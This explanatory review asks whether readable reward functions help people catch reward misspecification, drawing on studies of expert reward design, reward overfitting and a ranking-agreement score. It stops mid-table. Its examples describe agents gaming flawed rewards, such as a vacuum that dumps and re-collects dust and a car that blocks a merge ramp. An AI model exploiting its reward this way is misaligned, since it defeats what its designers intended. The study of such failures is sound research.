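# Does a Readable Reward Model Help People Find Its Flaws?

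## What a readable reward is and how to test whether it helps

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. A rule called the reward function gives each step a number, and training shifts the system towards behaviour that earns a high total. Engineers use the method for robots and game-playing programs, and AI companies use it to shape how chatbots answer. Only the score guides training, so a mistake in the reward function tends to become a mistake in the behaviour. Many researchers therefore want reward functions that people can read, because they expect readers to find the mistakes. Few experiments have tested that expectation directly.

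### Rewards, returns and expectations

Take a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owner wants a clean living room, intact furniture and a job that does not drag on all evening. An engineer turns those wishes into a reward function: 2 points for each gram of dust the machine picks up, minus 5 for each bump into furniture, minus 0.1 for each minute of running. One recorded run is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. Suppose the machine runs for 30 minutes, picks up 20 grams and hits one chair leg. Its return, the sum of rewards over the run, is 40 − 5 − 3 = 32. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the return of a trajectory τ as

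G(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where s is a state and a an action. Training looks for the policy, the rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected G. Many systems also discount, which means that they shrink later rewards a little at each step.

A reward function can be learned instead of written by hand. People compare pairs of trajectories, or pairs of chatbot answers, and pick the better one, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. The learned function is called a reward model. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes the standard assumption that a person picks trajectory h over h′ with probability σ(G(h) − G(h′)), where G is a trajectory's return and σ is the logistic function. Under that assumption, a person picks a trajectory with a return of 32 over one with a return of 31 about 73% of the time. The fitted model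 is usually a large neural network, and its owners have trouble knowing which considerations it rewards.

A reward is misspecified when the behaviour that scores best is not what the designers wanted. The usual formal definition, given in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), is that a training reward is misspecified if it ranks outcomes differently from a true objective that nobody observes. That definition is of limited use to someone checking a reward, because they can't compare the reward with the true objective.

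*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) starts instead from the user, who expects the machine to reach some states and avoid others, and who also has beliefs about what the machine can do. Each expectation is written as a limit on how often the machine occupies a set of states. For example, "never on the stairs" means a frequency of zero. A reward is "human-sufficient" if, in the world as the user imagines it, every policy the user thinks the reward might produce meets all the expectations. It is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the machine's actual world breaks an expectation.

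Their smallest example has two switches. One takes the machine to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has mixed them up. The supervisor writes a reward that favours the switch they believe is safe, and the machine ends up in the unsafe state. Rereading the reward wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the reward would be correct if the supervisor's belief were true. Mechergui and Sreedharan's account covers flaws that come from misunderstanding and leaves out transcription errors, such as a bug in the reward code.

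### Four readable forms

The vacuum cleaner's reward can take any of the forms that researchers call interpretable.

| Form | The vacuum cleaner's reward | What a reader can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted features | 2 × grams of dust − 5 × bumps − 0.1 × minutes | Three numbers and their signs |
| Decision tree | Did it bump anything this minute? If yes, −5. If no, did it pick up more than half a gram? If yes, +1.5; if no, −0.1 | The path of questions behind each reward |
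| Commented code | `if bumped: reward -= 5  # protect furniture` and similar lines | The logic, and the variables it uses |
| Rubric | "No visible dust remains" (+5); "The machine struck furniture" (−3); "It finished within the hour" (+1) | Criteria in plain words, with weights |

Weighted sums are the oldest and simplest form of readable reward. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn reward trees from human preferences. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) presents these trees as a compromise between linear models, which can express little, and neural networks, which people cannot follow. Rewards written as code became popular once language models could write them. In *Eureka* (2023), a language model writes rewards for simulated robots, and the paper contrasts one clean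 machine-written reward with a human-written one full of commented-out blocks.

Rubrics are now common in the training of language models. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes 7 to 20 items for each prompt, with labels that run from "Essential" to "Pitfall". *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a second model judges whether each item holds. Items that hold raise the reward if their weights are positive and lower it if their weights are negative. A rubric can have hundreds of items. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gaebler, Isley and colleagues derived 329 from the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, and used 89 of them in their experiments. Anyone can understand an item such as "no visible dust remains", but the verdict on it comes from a neural network, which is not readable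 in the same way.

### Three kinds of flaw

A reader can catch some flaws, such as a wrong sign or weight, with only the number and some common sense. If the engineer types +5 for a bump, the machine earns points for ramming chairs. If the engineer types −0.05, a bump loses the machine fewer points than a minute of running time does, so it will hit furniture to finish sooner.

A readable reward doesn't show what it leaves out. The reward above has no term for noise, so a run at three in the morning scores as well as a run at noon. To notice the omission, readers have to draw on their own knowledge of homes and sleep. Rewards written as code have the same problem. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) says that code rewards are fairly interpretable and easy to modify, but warns that a program can be precise and still misaligned when the variables available to it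 leave out something important.

The most awkward flaw occurs when every line of the reward looks right but the highest-scoring behaviour is bad. Suppose the vacuum cleaner can tip out its own bin. After its first run, it dumps the 20 grams on the carpet and collects them again in 20 minutes, for another 40 − 2 = 38 points, and it can repeat this until the battery dies. The reward for dust and the two penalties are each sensible. A reader finds the flaw only by asking which behaviour would earn the most points, and an owner who believes that the bin opens only by hand will not think of this one.

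*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example in which a learning system controls a car joining a highway. The designers want short commutes, so they reward average speed, which at first seems equivalent. Small policies let the car merge, but larger ones stop it on the ramp so that the far more numerous cars on the highway keep their speed. This raises the average speed but leaves the passenger in the stopped car stuck on the ramp. The same reward, with identical text, can therefore be harmless with a weak learner and harmful with a strong one.

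Marklund and colleagues show that a small fault in a reward can make the worst policy look best. In their example, a machine spends long stretches in a common state, can pass through a "means" state with a reward of −1, and then reaches a goal with a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state. Now suppose the reward for being in the means state is set to M/20, as encouragement. If the wait in the common state lasts about a hundred steps, the full circuit earns roughly M/100 per step, while staying in the means state earns M/20. The best policy under this reward is to stay there forever, which averages −1 per step under the true reward, the worst score available. They also prove that the standard method of fitting a reward to human choices can produce this fault, because people tend to choose what leads to good things later and the method treats those choices as liking the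 thing itself.

These categories overlap (M/20 is also a wrong number), but each requires something different from a reader. They may also differ in how much harm they do. Pan and colleagues trained systems on nine deliberately misspecified rewards. Of the four with wrong weights, one led to a drop in true performance. Of the five that measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing in too narrow a place, four did. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but they don't support the hope that the visible errors are the ones that matter.

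### From reading to correcting

The argument for readable rewards is that a person who can read the reward can predict what behaviour it favours, notice when that behaviour is wrong, and correct the reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the best reason to hope this is true, which is that goals may be simpler than the means of reaching them. It uses an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor to an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of a local driver's turns but can predict that the car will arrive at the airport. If that is typical, the reward is easier to audit than the system's behaviour, and this advantage grows as systems become more capable. Each step from reading the reward to correcting it can still fail even if the others succeed.

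People can fail to understand a readable reward simply because there is too much of it to read. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports experiments in which people understood rewards less well when they had more features, and found the work more taxing.

Somebody who has read every line of a reward can still fail to predict its scores. Researchers use "simulatability" for how well a person can predict a model's output, which for a reward is a score, from its inputs and visible internals. The owner of the vacuum cleaner can compute the score of any run by hand and still not know which run scores highest. A rubric's printed weights can also be misleading. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the difference between the average score a judge gives to answers that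 meet the criterion and the average it gives to answers that do not. The criterion's influence on the expected reward is its weight times its gain. With one small language model as judge, the gains averaged about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. If two criteria have the same printed weight, one with a gain one standard deviation above the average therefore has more than twice the influence of one with a gain equally far below it.

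Michaud and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the reward in a small grid game, where a player earns 1 point for covering a goal block. Probing showed that the network had instead learned to give 1 when no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise. They then tested the network in a version with two goal blocks, where one always stays visible. It gave about 0 at the goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. A reader who knew the mechanism would have predicted failure, but players trained on this reward did almost as well as players trained on the true one, because reaching the goal still earned the highest reward.

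Whether a reader notices a flaw depends on what they believe about the machine. In the example of the two switches, the supervisor reads the reward correctly and confidently predicts the behaviour, but notices nothing wrong.

Correction is a separate skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates monitoring, which depends on knowledge, from intervention, which requires the opportunity, ability and resources to change the system. A repair can also do damage. For example, an owner who sees the vacuum cleaner dumping dust might penalize it for opening its bin, and the machine would then never empty a full bin. Fan and colleagues tried to fix unequal gains by using the true labels to rescale every criterion to the same gain. On one dataset, the share of answer groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Mechergui and Sreedharan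 prove that in the two-switch case no reward both looks right to the confused supervisor and works, so someone has to correct the supervisor's belief before anyone can correct the reward.

### A fair test

People's opinions of a readable view are weak evidence that it works, because a display can make them feel informed without improving their judgment. Better evidence comes from testing whether they can find errors planted in the reward, since the experimenters then know the right answers. The experimenters should train a model on each altered reward to confirm that the planted error makes the model's behaviour worse. Otherwise they may mark a checker wrong for correctly accepting a harmless change.

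The test also needs sound rewards, including some that look suspicious. Michaud and colleagues cite a well-known result that adding a term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor, leaves the best policy unchanged. Such a term can look like an unearned bonus, but a checker who flags it has raised a false alarm. To settle doubtful cases, a checker can use Knox and colleagues' method of computing the returns of two trajectories, one of which everybody would call worse. This method showed that some published driving rewards give a crash a higher return than staying parked.

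A comparison group must do the same job without the readable view. Both groups get the same rewards, recordings of behaviour and time, and people are assigned to them at random. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) applies this design to a related problem. It planted 36 errors in a research paper that AI agents had written, then gave eight machine-learning researchers one hour to review the paper and its code. Four of them, chosen at random, also had an AI audit tool. The design is sound, but with only four people in each group, one unusually skilled reviewer could change the result.

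The experimenters then record four things: hits, false alarms, time and confidence. The hit rate is the share of flawed items that a checker flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the checker wrongly flags. A hit rate means little alone, because a checker who flags everything scores 100%. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test people on only one kind of item. The remedy is a measure of discrimination called d′ ("d-prime"):

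d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the checker cannot tell flawed items from sound ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the same approach for people who oversee AI systems, because it separates sensitivity to errors from readiness to report them.

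Imagine that Group A sees the readable reward and Group B does not, and that each checks 100 flawed and 100 sound items.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| False alarms | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| d′ | 0.84 − 0.25 ≈ 0.6 | 0.25 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.1 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 57% | 75% |

Group A finds more flaws, but it flags more of everything and is worse at telling flaws from non-flaws. Counting only hits would make the readable view look like a success. If Group B flagged more readily, it could reach Group A's 80 hits with only 40 false alarms, under the theory's usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width. The difference grows when flaws are rare. In a reward of 100 lines with 5 bad ones, Group A's rates would produce 61 flags to catch 4 flaws, and Group B's would produce 22 flags to catch 3. An auditor who has unlimited time and badly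 wants to avoid misses might still prefer Group A's list, so a report should give the hit and false-alarm rates alongside d′.

The same arithmetic can measure overreliance, which is accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looks at cases where a person first disagreed with an AI adviser, and counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm.

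A test should also compare checkers' confidence with their accuracy. Checkers are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the judgments they make with 80% confidence are right. A group that averages 85% confidence and 60% accuracy is overconfident by 25 points. A readable view could raise confidence without changing d′. That would be worse than no effect, because confident checkers stop looking for flaws and approve the reward model.

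### Why evidence from similar tasks matters

Almost nobody has run this full test on rewards. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) had 14 robotics experts write rewards for simplified driving tasks, but it compared ways of choosing test situations for the experts, rather than readable and unreadable rewards. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) measured how well 124 participants understood an agent, which is only part of the full test. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) developed explanations meant to help users judge a reward, but tested them on a computer model standing in for a human.

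People have been checking formal specifications, prediction models with visible weights, spreadsheets and computer programs for much longer than they have been checking readable rewards. In those tasks too, a person inspects the internals for faults, and experimenters have often known where the faults were. But a wrong spreadsheet formula gives a wrong number, which a patient reader can recompute, whereas a reward with a bad optimum does harm only once something optimises it. Formal specifications come closest to sharing that trait. Evidence from the other tasks is mainly relevant to wrong weights and missing considerations.

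## Experts who wrote rewards they could read and still got them wrong

The person who has just written a readable reward is as well placed as anyone to understand it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 30 reinforcement-learning practitioners wrote rewards that consisted of only four numbers. Most of these rewards worked in the easy version of the task, but fewer than half worked in the hard version.

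### The Hungry-Thirsty task

The practitioners worked on a small simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty. Singh, Lewis and Barto devised it in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) to study how evolution might shape rewards. The world is a square grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. On each step, the agent can move one square, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking ends thirst, but on every later step thirst returns with probability 0.1. To eat as much as possible, the agent has to travel back and forth between the food and the water.

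In Booth and colleagues' version, the agent lives for 200 steps, and its true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define it. The table shows the reward that copies the true score next to the rewards that two participants, P23 and P25, wrote.

| State of the agent | Copy of the true score | P23 | P25 |
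|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Every expert could have used the copy, and every available learning algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of the experts added something to it. Practitioners call this shaping. They reward the agent for progress as well as success, because an agent that seldom receives a reward learns slowly.

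Shaping can help in this world. Singh and colleagues searched 3,240 reward functions by computer, and the best one gave a hungry agent a slightly higher reward when it was not thirsty (−0.01) than when it was (−0.05). Performance peaked at that gap of 0.04 and was quite sensitive to its size. Other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but made that state so attractive that the agent ate too rarely. The corresponding gap in P23's reward function is 0.55.

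### One hour to write four numbers

Booth and colleagues recruited one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five research master's students and seven advanced undergraduates at four US research universities. Each had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth.

In an hour-long session, participants read the rules, then chose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, thinking aloud as they worked. They trained an agent, looked at the results and tried again, with a minimum of three agents. The software plotted the true score and the return under the participant's own reward, and mapped where the agent spent its time. Participants could also watch a trained agent during an episode. After 55 minutes they submitted their best combination. They knew the researchers would train a fresh agent from it and pay a $10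 bonus for a place in the top ten. They therefore had much more to go on than a readable reward, because they could also see the true score and the behaviour the reward produced.

The researchers judged the submissions using value iteration, which computes a near-optimal policy from the full rules of the world, so that they wouldn't mistake bad luck in training for a bad reward. For a given placement of food and water, they computed one policy from the copy of the true score and another from the participant's reward and discount factor, then ran both for 100 episodes. They counted the reward as valid for that placement if the two policies had the same true score. This criterion is strict because a near miss counts as a failure, and a badly chosen discount factor could make a submission fail even if its four reward values were good.

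The first 12 participants worked on a 6 × 6 grid. They struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

| | Valid with food and water close together | Valid with them as far apart as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 grid (5 or 16 steps apart) | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 4 × 4 grid (3 or 9 steps apart) | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| All participants | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

So at least 11 experts wrote a reward that was right for one placement and wrong for another, although they were asked to write one that worked for every placement. The 47% comes from only 30 participants, so the true rate among similar experts could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 64%.

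Some participants may never have seen the hard case, in which food and water are in opposite corners. This occurs in 4 of the 12 possible placements, and the software drew a new placement for each training run, so someone who trained only the required three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing it. That person could have found the flaw only by reasoning from the numbers, not by watching the agent.

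### Judging a reward state by state

Recordings of participants thinking aloud suggest why that reasoning failed. Booth and colleagues labelled every statement in the transcripts, grouped the labels into themes, and found that 83% of the experts had chosen their numbers by weighing how good it is to be in each state. P25, for example, gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty as the best state and −1 to being hungry and thirsty as the worst, and considered avoiding thirst more important than avoiding hunger. The resulting reward looks like a sensible ranking, but according to the paper, the best policy under it is to stay at the water and drink forever.

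The researchers call this a myopic reading of the reward. A learning algorithm adds up rewards over time, so a modest reward collected on every step may outweigh a large one collected only occasionally. Only 30% of the experts mentioned accumulation or how often the agent would visit a state. The researchers identify this neglect as the main cause of the invalid rewards, but their evidence is what the experts happened to say aloud, and they report no comparison of validity rates between those who mentioned accumulation and those who did not. Knox and Stone had reported the same habit in 2015 among non-experts who trained agents by giving them feedback.

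The myopic reading is closely related to a fault that Marklund and colleagues analyse, that of rewarding a means as if it were an end. A hungry agent is better off when it isn't thirsty, because it can then go and eat. Somebody who rates states by how good they are to be in will count those prospects, and so will write down something close to the state's value, which is the reward expected to follow from it. Marklund and colleagues expect this to do serious harm when high-reward states are hard to visit often and the agent can occupy some low-reward states with good prospects as much as it likes. Hungry-Thirsty meets both conditions, because thirst keeps interrupting the agent's meals, while an agent that stays at the water can be free of thirst for ten of every eleven steps.

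The four-number format makes the fault hard to avoid for anyone who wants to guide the agent with bonus rewards. The harmless kind of bonus, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), would reward the agent when it quenches its thirst and take the reward back when thirst returns. Four numbers attached to states can't do this, because the agent receives a state's number on every step for as long as the state lasts.

Knowing about accumulation did not always help. P23, one of the few who raised it, submitted a reward with two features that P23 had criticized during the session. The first was a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, which P23 said was "not the way to go". The second was a negative reward for being hungry and thirsty, which P23 said would make things worse because the agent would rather collect points at the water than look for food.

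### Why P23's numbers look fine

Booth and colleagues report that P23's reward is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners. When they are as far apart as possible, the best policy keeps the agent hungry but not thirsty. A rough calculation shows how distance causes this. It assumes that moves never fail and that an agent that becomes thirsty on its way to the food turns back, because it cannot eat while thirsty. It also considers only the long-run average reward per step, ignoring discounting and the 200-step limit.

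Suppose first that the agent stays at the water. After each drink, it goes ten steps on average without thirst, earning 0.5 for each, then loses 0.05 on one thirsty step before it drinks again. That makes 4.95 points in 11 steps, or 0.45 per step.

Now suppose that it travels to food d steps away. It arrives before thirst strikes with probability 0.9ᵈ. A successful trip then consists of

- d + 1 steps hungry but not thirsty, at 0.5 each;
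- about nine steps fed and not thirsty, at 1.0 each;
- one step on which thirst strikes as it eats, at 0.5;
- d steps back to the water, hungry and thirsty, at −0.05 each.

The total is 10 + 0.45d points in 2d + 11 steps. On a failed trip, the agent walks out, gets thirsty and walks back without eating.

| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the food | 73% | 39% |
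| Successful trip | 11.35 points in 17 steps | 14.05 points in 29 steps |
| Average failed trip | 0.8 points in 4.9 steps | 1.9 points in 9.6 steps |
| Travelling, per step | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Staying at the water, per step | 0.45 | 0.45 |

When the food is 3 steps away, travelling earns more, and the agent eats. When it is 9 steps away, even a successful trip earns only 0.48 per step, hardly more than staying put, and most trips fail. The agent therefore earns more reward by staying at the water, where its true score is zero, although by the same calculation it would be fed for about 45 of its 200 steps if it travelled. The two policies earn the same at a distance between 6 and 7 steps. This agrees with the paper's finding, and the large grid shows the same pattern, with 0.51 per step for food 5 steps away and 0.29 for food 16 steps away.

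P25's reward goes wrong in a similar way. It gives the agent about 0.18 per step for staying at the water. Trips of 3 steps earn 0.32 per step, so by this calculation the agent would still eat if the food were close, but trips of 9 steps lose 0.08 per step.

The trouble with P23's reward comes from the 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, although none of its four numbers is plainly wrong, as a flipped sign would be. If the other three numbers stay the same, travelling between food and water earns more than staying at the water only when this number is below about 0.76 with the food 3 steps away, or below about 0.38 with the food 9 steps away. At 0.5, the agent therefore earns more by travelling in the first case and by staying in the second. These limits don't appear in the reward because they depend on the distance between food and water and on how quickly thirst returns. Knowing all four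 numbers is therefore not enough to tell whether the reward is sound. The reader also has to think of the policy of staying at the water and compare its total reward with that of travelling in the worst placement the agent might face.

### Rewards that suit one learner

The best policy under a reward is only part of what decides how an agent turns out, because real learning algorithms often fall short of it. Booth and colleagues therefore also looked for what they call reward overfitting. Let M be the true score, and let a learning context be an algorithm, its settings and an environment. A reward r₁ is overfit to a set of contexts D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

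E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁], but E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D],

where D is the wider range of contexts. In words, r₁ wins where its designer tested it and loses in general.

They first showed in computer experiments that this can happen. They trained ten agents on each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by true score. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1) was 0.07, so a pair of rewards kept the same order hardly more often than by chance. Changing the learning algorithm also reordered much of the ranking of 107 rewards that the experts had written. Over 5,000 training episodes, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] gave agents a total of 232,055 fed steps with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain copy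 of the true score.

The experts tried an average of 4.1 different rewards each, and many passed over a better one than they submitted. The researchers retrained agents on every reward a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as overfitting if, with at least one algorithm, a rejected reward beat the submitted one by 20,000 fed steps, or four per episode. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy placement, 15 (68%) had overfitted. For example, P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Divided by 100, the submitted reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the one P20 abandoned. Multiplying a reward by 100 does not change which policy is best, but it can disrupt a neural network's training.

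The 68% is weaker evidence than the validity results. One bad result among three algorithms was enough to include a participant in that figure. Averaging over the three algorithms instead lowers it to 11 of 24 (46%). The test also excluded the algorithm each participant had chosen, so it does not establish that the submitted reward was the better one in the context it was written for, as the formal definition requires. And because the bonus depended on how the reward did with the participant's own algorithm, it was reasonable to submit a reward tailored to that algorithm.

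### Writing a reward and checking one

The experts in this study were designing rewards, and an auditor might be better at finding the flaws. Designers want the agent to learn quickly, and may keep a dubious number because training went well with it. They may also be attached to their own reasoning. Someone whose only task is to find fault with the finished reward might think sooner of the agent that never leaves the water. The researchers did not ask anyone to sort sound rewards from flawed ones, so the study gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate.

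The study also had no group that worked without a readable reward. Such a group might have done even worse, so we can't tell from the study whether readability helped. It does show that readability was not enough to prevent mistakes, even for people with training in a world whose rules fit on half a page. It is less certain how far this applies to other tasks, because the study used only one domain. A quarter of its experts were also undergraduates, although the paper does not suggest that they made most of the mistakes.

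A later experiment had more encouraging results for reading rewards. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, showed 15 people, most of them without any training in AI, tables of scores for a robot or a self-driving car and asked which of three videos showed the behaviour that would result. They chose correctly 91% of the time. Writing scores was harder. When another 15 people saw a behaviour and had to write scores that would produce it, 47% of their answers were correct, though this rose to 67% in two follow-up versions.

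The 91% is probably weak evidence about rewards like P23's. Rani and colleagues used tasks without chance events, in which the agent could not get stuck in a loop, and they caution that their results may not extend to more complex settings. An agent that can't loop can't fall into the Hungry-Thirsty trap of collecting a small reward forever. The participants were also shown the right behaviour as one of three options, whereas an auditor has to come up with it unaided.

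Practitioners seldom check a reward by working out how it would score different behaviours. Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 people, from two large companies and two universities, who had designed a reward within the past year. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error, 18 had judged it by watching the trained agent, and only two had scored example trajectories. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) still describes trial and error as the common practice among experts. It proposes that designers list the outcomes they care about, choose a small set of measurable ones, and set the weights by asking a person to compare pairs of whole trajectories, so that the person never has to assign a number to a single state. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) also used whole trajectories, in a study where practitioners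 chose between rewards drawn from those written by the 30 experts discussed above.

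## Choosing and tuning rewards with a score of agreement with human rankings

Most people find it easier to say which of two drives was better than how many points to deduct for a crash. Muslimani and colleagues therefore test rewards against human rankings. A person ranks some recorded trajectories, a program ranks the same trajectories by their return, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how closely the two rankings agree. In two small experiments, practitioners picked and tuned rewards better when they could see the coefficient. Everyone in both experiments could read the rewards, so the results concern what people gain from also seeing a reward's consequences.

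### From two rankings to one number

The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. It covers the pairs of trajectories that the person has compared. Let P be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. Let X₀ be the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ the number that tie only in the person's ranking. Then

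σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

A value of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means exact reversal.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with a driving reward that gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a gamble that ends in a safe trip 90% of the time and a crash 10% of the time, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

| Option | Return | Place by return | Place by likely human preference |
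|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% safe trip, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The four options make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on whether the gamble beats staying parked, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

Doubling the crash penalty to 100 would fix this. The gamble would then average −1, below staying parked, and the coefficient would rise to 1. But the new reward would still favour driving over parking for a car that crashed on one trip in twelve, and the coefficient would not reflect this unless someone had compared those two options.

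Muslimani and colleagues also prove that adding the harmless shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward does not change the coefficient, as long as the trajectories in each comparison have the same distribution of starting states. Over an endless run the added terms cancel, leaving only a constant that depends on the starting state. An auditor who relies on the coefficient therefore won't mistake such a term for a flaw. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient either, so a designer can't use it to detect a reward scale that will disrupt training.

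### Picking the better of two rewards

The first experiment had 11 participants, all of whom had done research on reinforcement learning. They worked with the Hungry-Thirsty world, in which an agent has to drink before it can eat. After taking a quiz and practicing the game, they studied video clips of 12 trajectories, ranked in an order that the researchers said came from a domain expert. They then chose which of two rewards better matched the expert's preferences. Each participant made four choices seeing only the rewards, four seeing the coefficient as well, and four seeing the rewards, the coefficient and a plot of where the rankings differed. The clips stayed available throughout.

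To decide which reward in a pair was better, the researchers trained agents on both, using three algorithms and a range of settings, and counted the steps on which the agents were not hungry.

| | Rewards alone | With coefficient | With coefficient and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better reward | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time | 661 seconds | 334 seconds | 393 seconds |

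With the rewards alone, 55% of participants did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. For choices between two options, d′ is √2 times z(share correct), so it was about 0.5 with the rewards alone and 2.1 with the coefficient. The differences in time were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the times don't include the work of producing the expert's ranking.

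The choices were not close calls. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than 2 fed steps out of 200, while those trained on the better one averaged between 30 and 52. One pair differed in a single number:

| State of the agent | Better reward | Worse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −5 | −5 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 3.25 | 3.25 |
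| Fed, not thirsty | 5 | 5 |
| Average fed steps | 32 | 1 |

An agent that never leaves the water averages −0.45 per step under the better reward and 0.9 under the worse one, by the same calculation as for expert P23's reward. Readers who judge a reward state by state have no reason to calculate these averages.

Some practitioners can probably read such rewards well. Three of the 11 participants chose correctly every time from the rewards alone, and guessing would produce three or more perfect records only about 3% of the time. Six of the others did worse with the rewards alone than with the aids, even though they spent longer without the aids. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the result.

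The jump from 65% to 93% overstates how much the coefficient would help in practice. The researchers ranked the 12 trajectories themselves, without an expert, by the number of fed steps, which they also used to decide which reward was better. The coefficient therefore partly revealed the answer, and a participant could do well by picking the reward with the higher coefficient without reading either one. The study had no group that saw the coefficient but not the rewards, so it can't show whether reading added anything. Most participants said that the aids improved their understanding of the rewards, but their choices can't confirm it.

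The 12 trajectories also came from a single layout, with food and water in adjacent corners. P23's reward, which fails only when the two are far apart, would probably rank well-fed agents above idle ones in this layout, so it would look sound. The researchers checked whether 12 trajectories were enough. Across 54 rewards, coefficients from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with coefficients from 1,200, and with 25 trajectories the average was 0.93. But they drew the small and large sets in the same way, so the check doesn't cover other layouts.

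### Tuning eight weights

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task and used real human judgments. In the simulation Lunar Lander, a craft must land between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features: changes in distance to the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact, use of the side and main engines, crashing, and landing safely. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips, without seeing any numbers, and picked the better clip in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs and adjusted the weights to match the researcher's choices.

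The 11 participants all had advanced degrees and used reinforcement learning in their work. The researchers randomly assigned six to see the coefficient and five to work without it. Both groups had descriptions and code for the features, and saw the returns of both trajectories in each pair after every adjustment. The control group could therefore find the disagreements by going down the list of pairs, since the coefficient only added them up.

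The researchers trained agents on each final reward and recorded 125 attempts at landing. For the group with the coefficient, an average of 63% of attempts reached the pad, compared with 20% for the group without it. The group with the coefficient also reported a lower workload (2.8 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale), though it made nearly as many adjustments (an average of 44 against 50).

The individual results are more mixed than the averages.

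| Final coefficient | Saw it while tuning? | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
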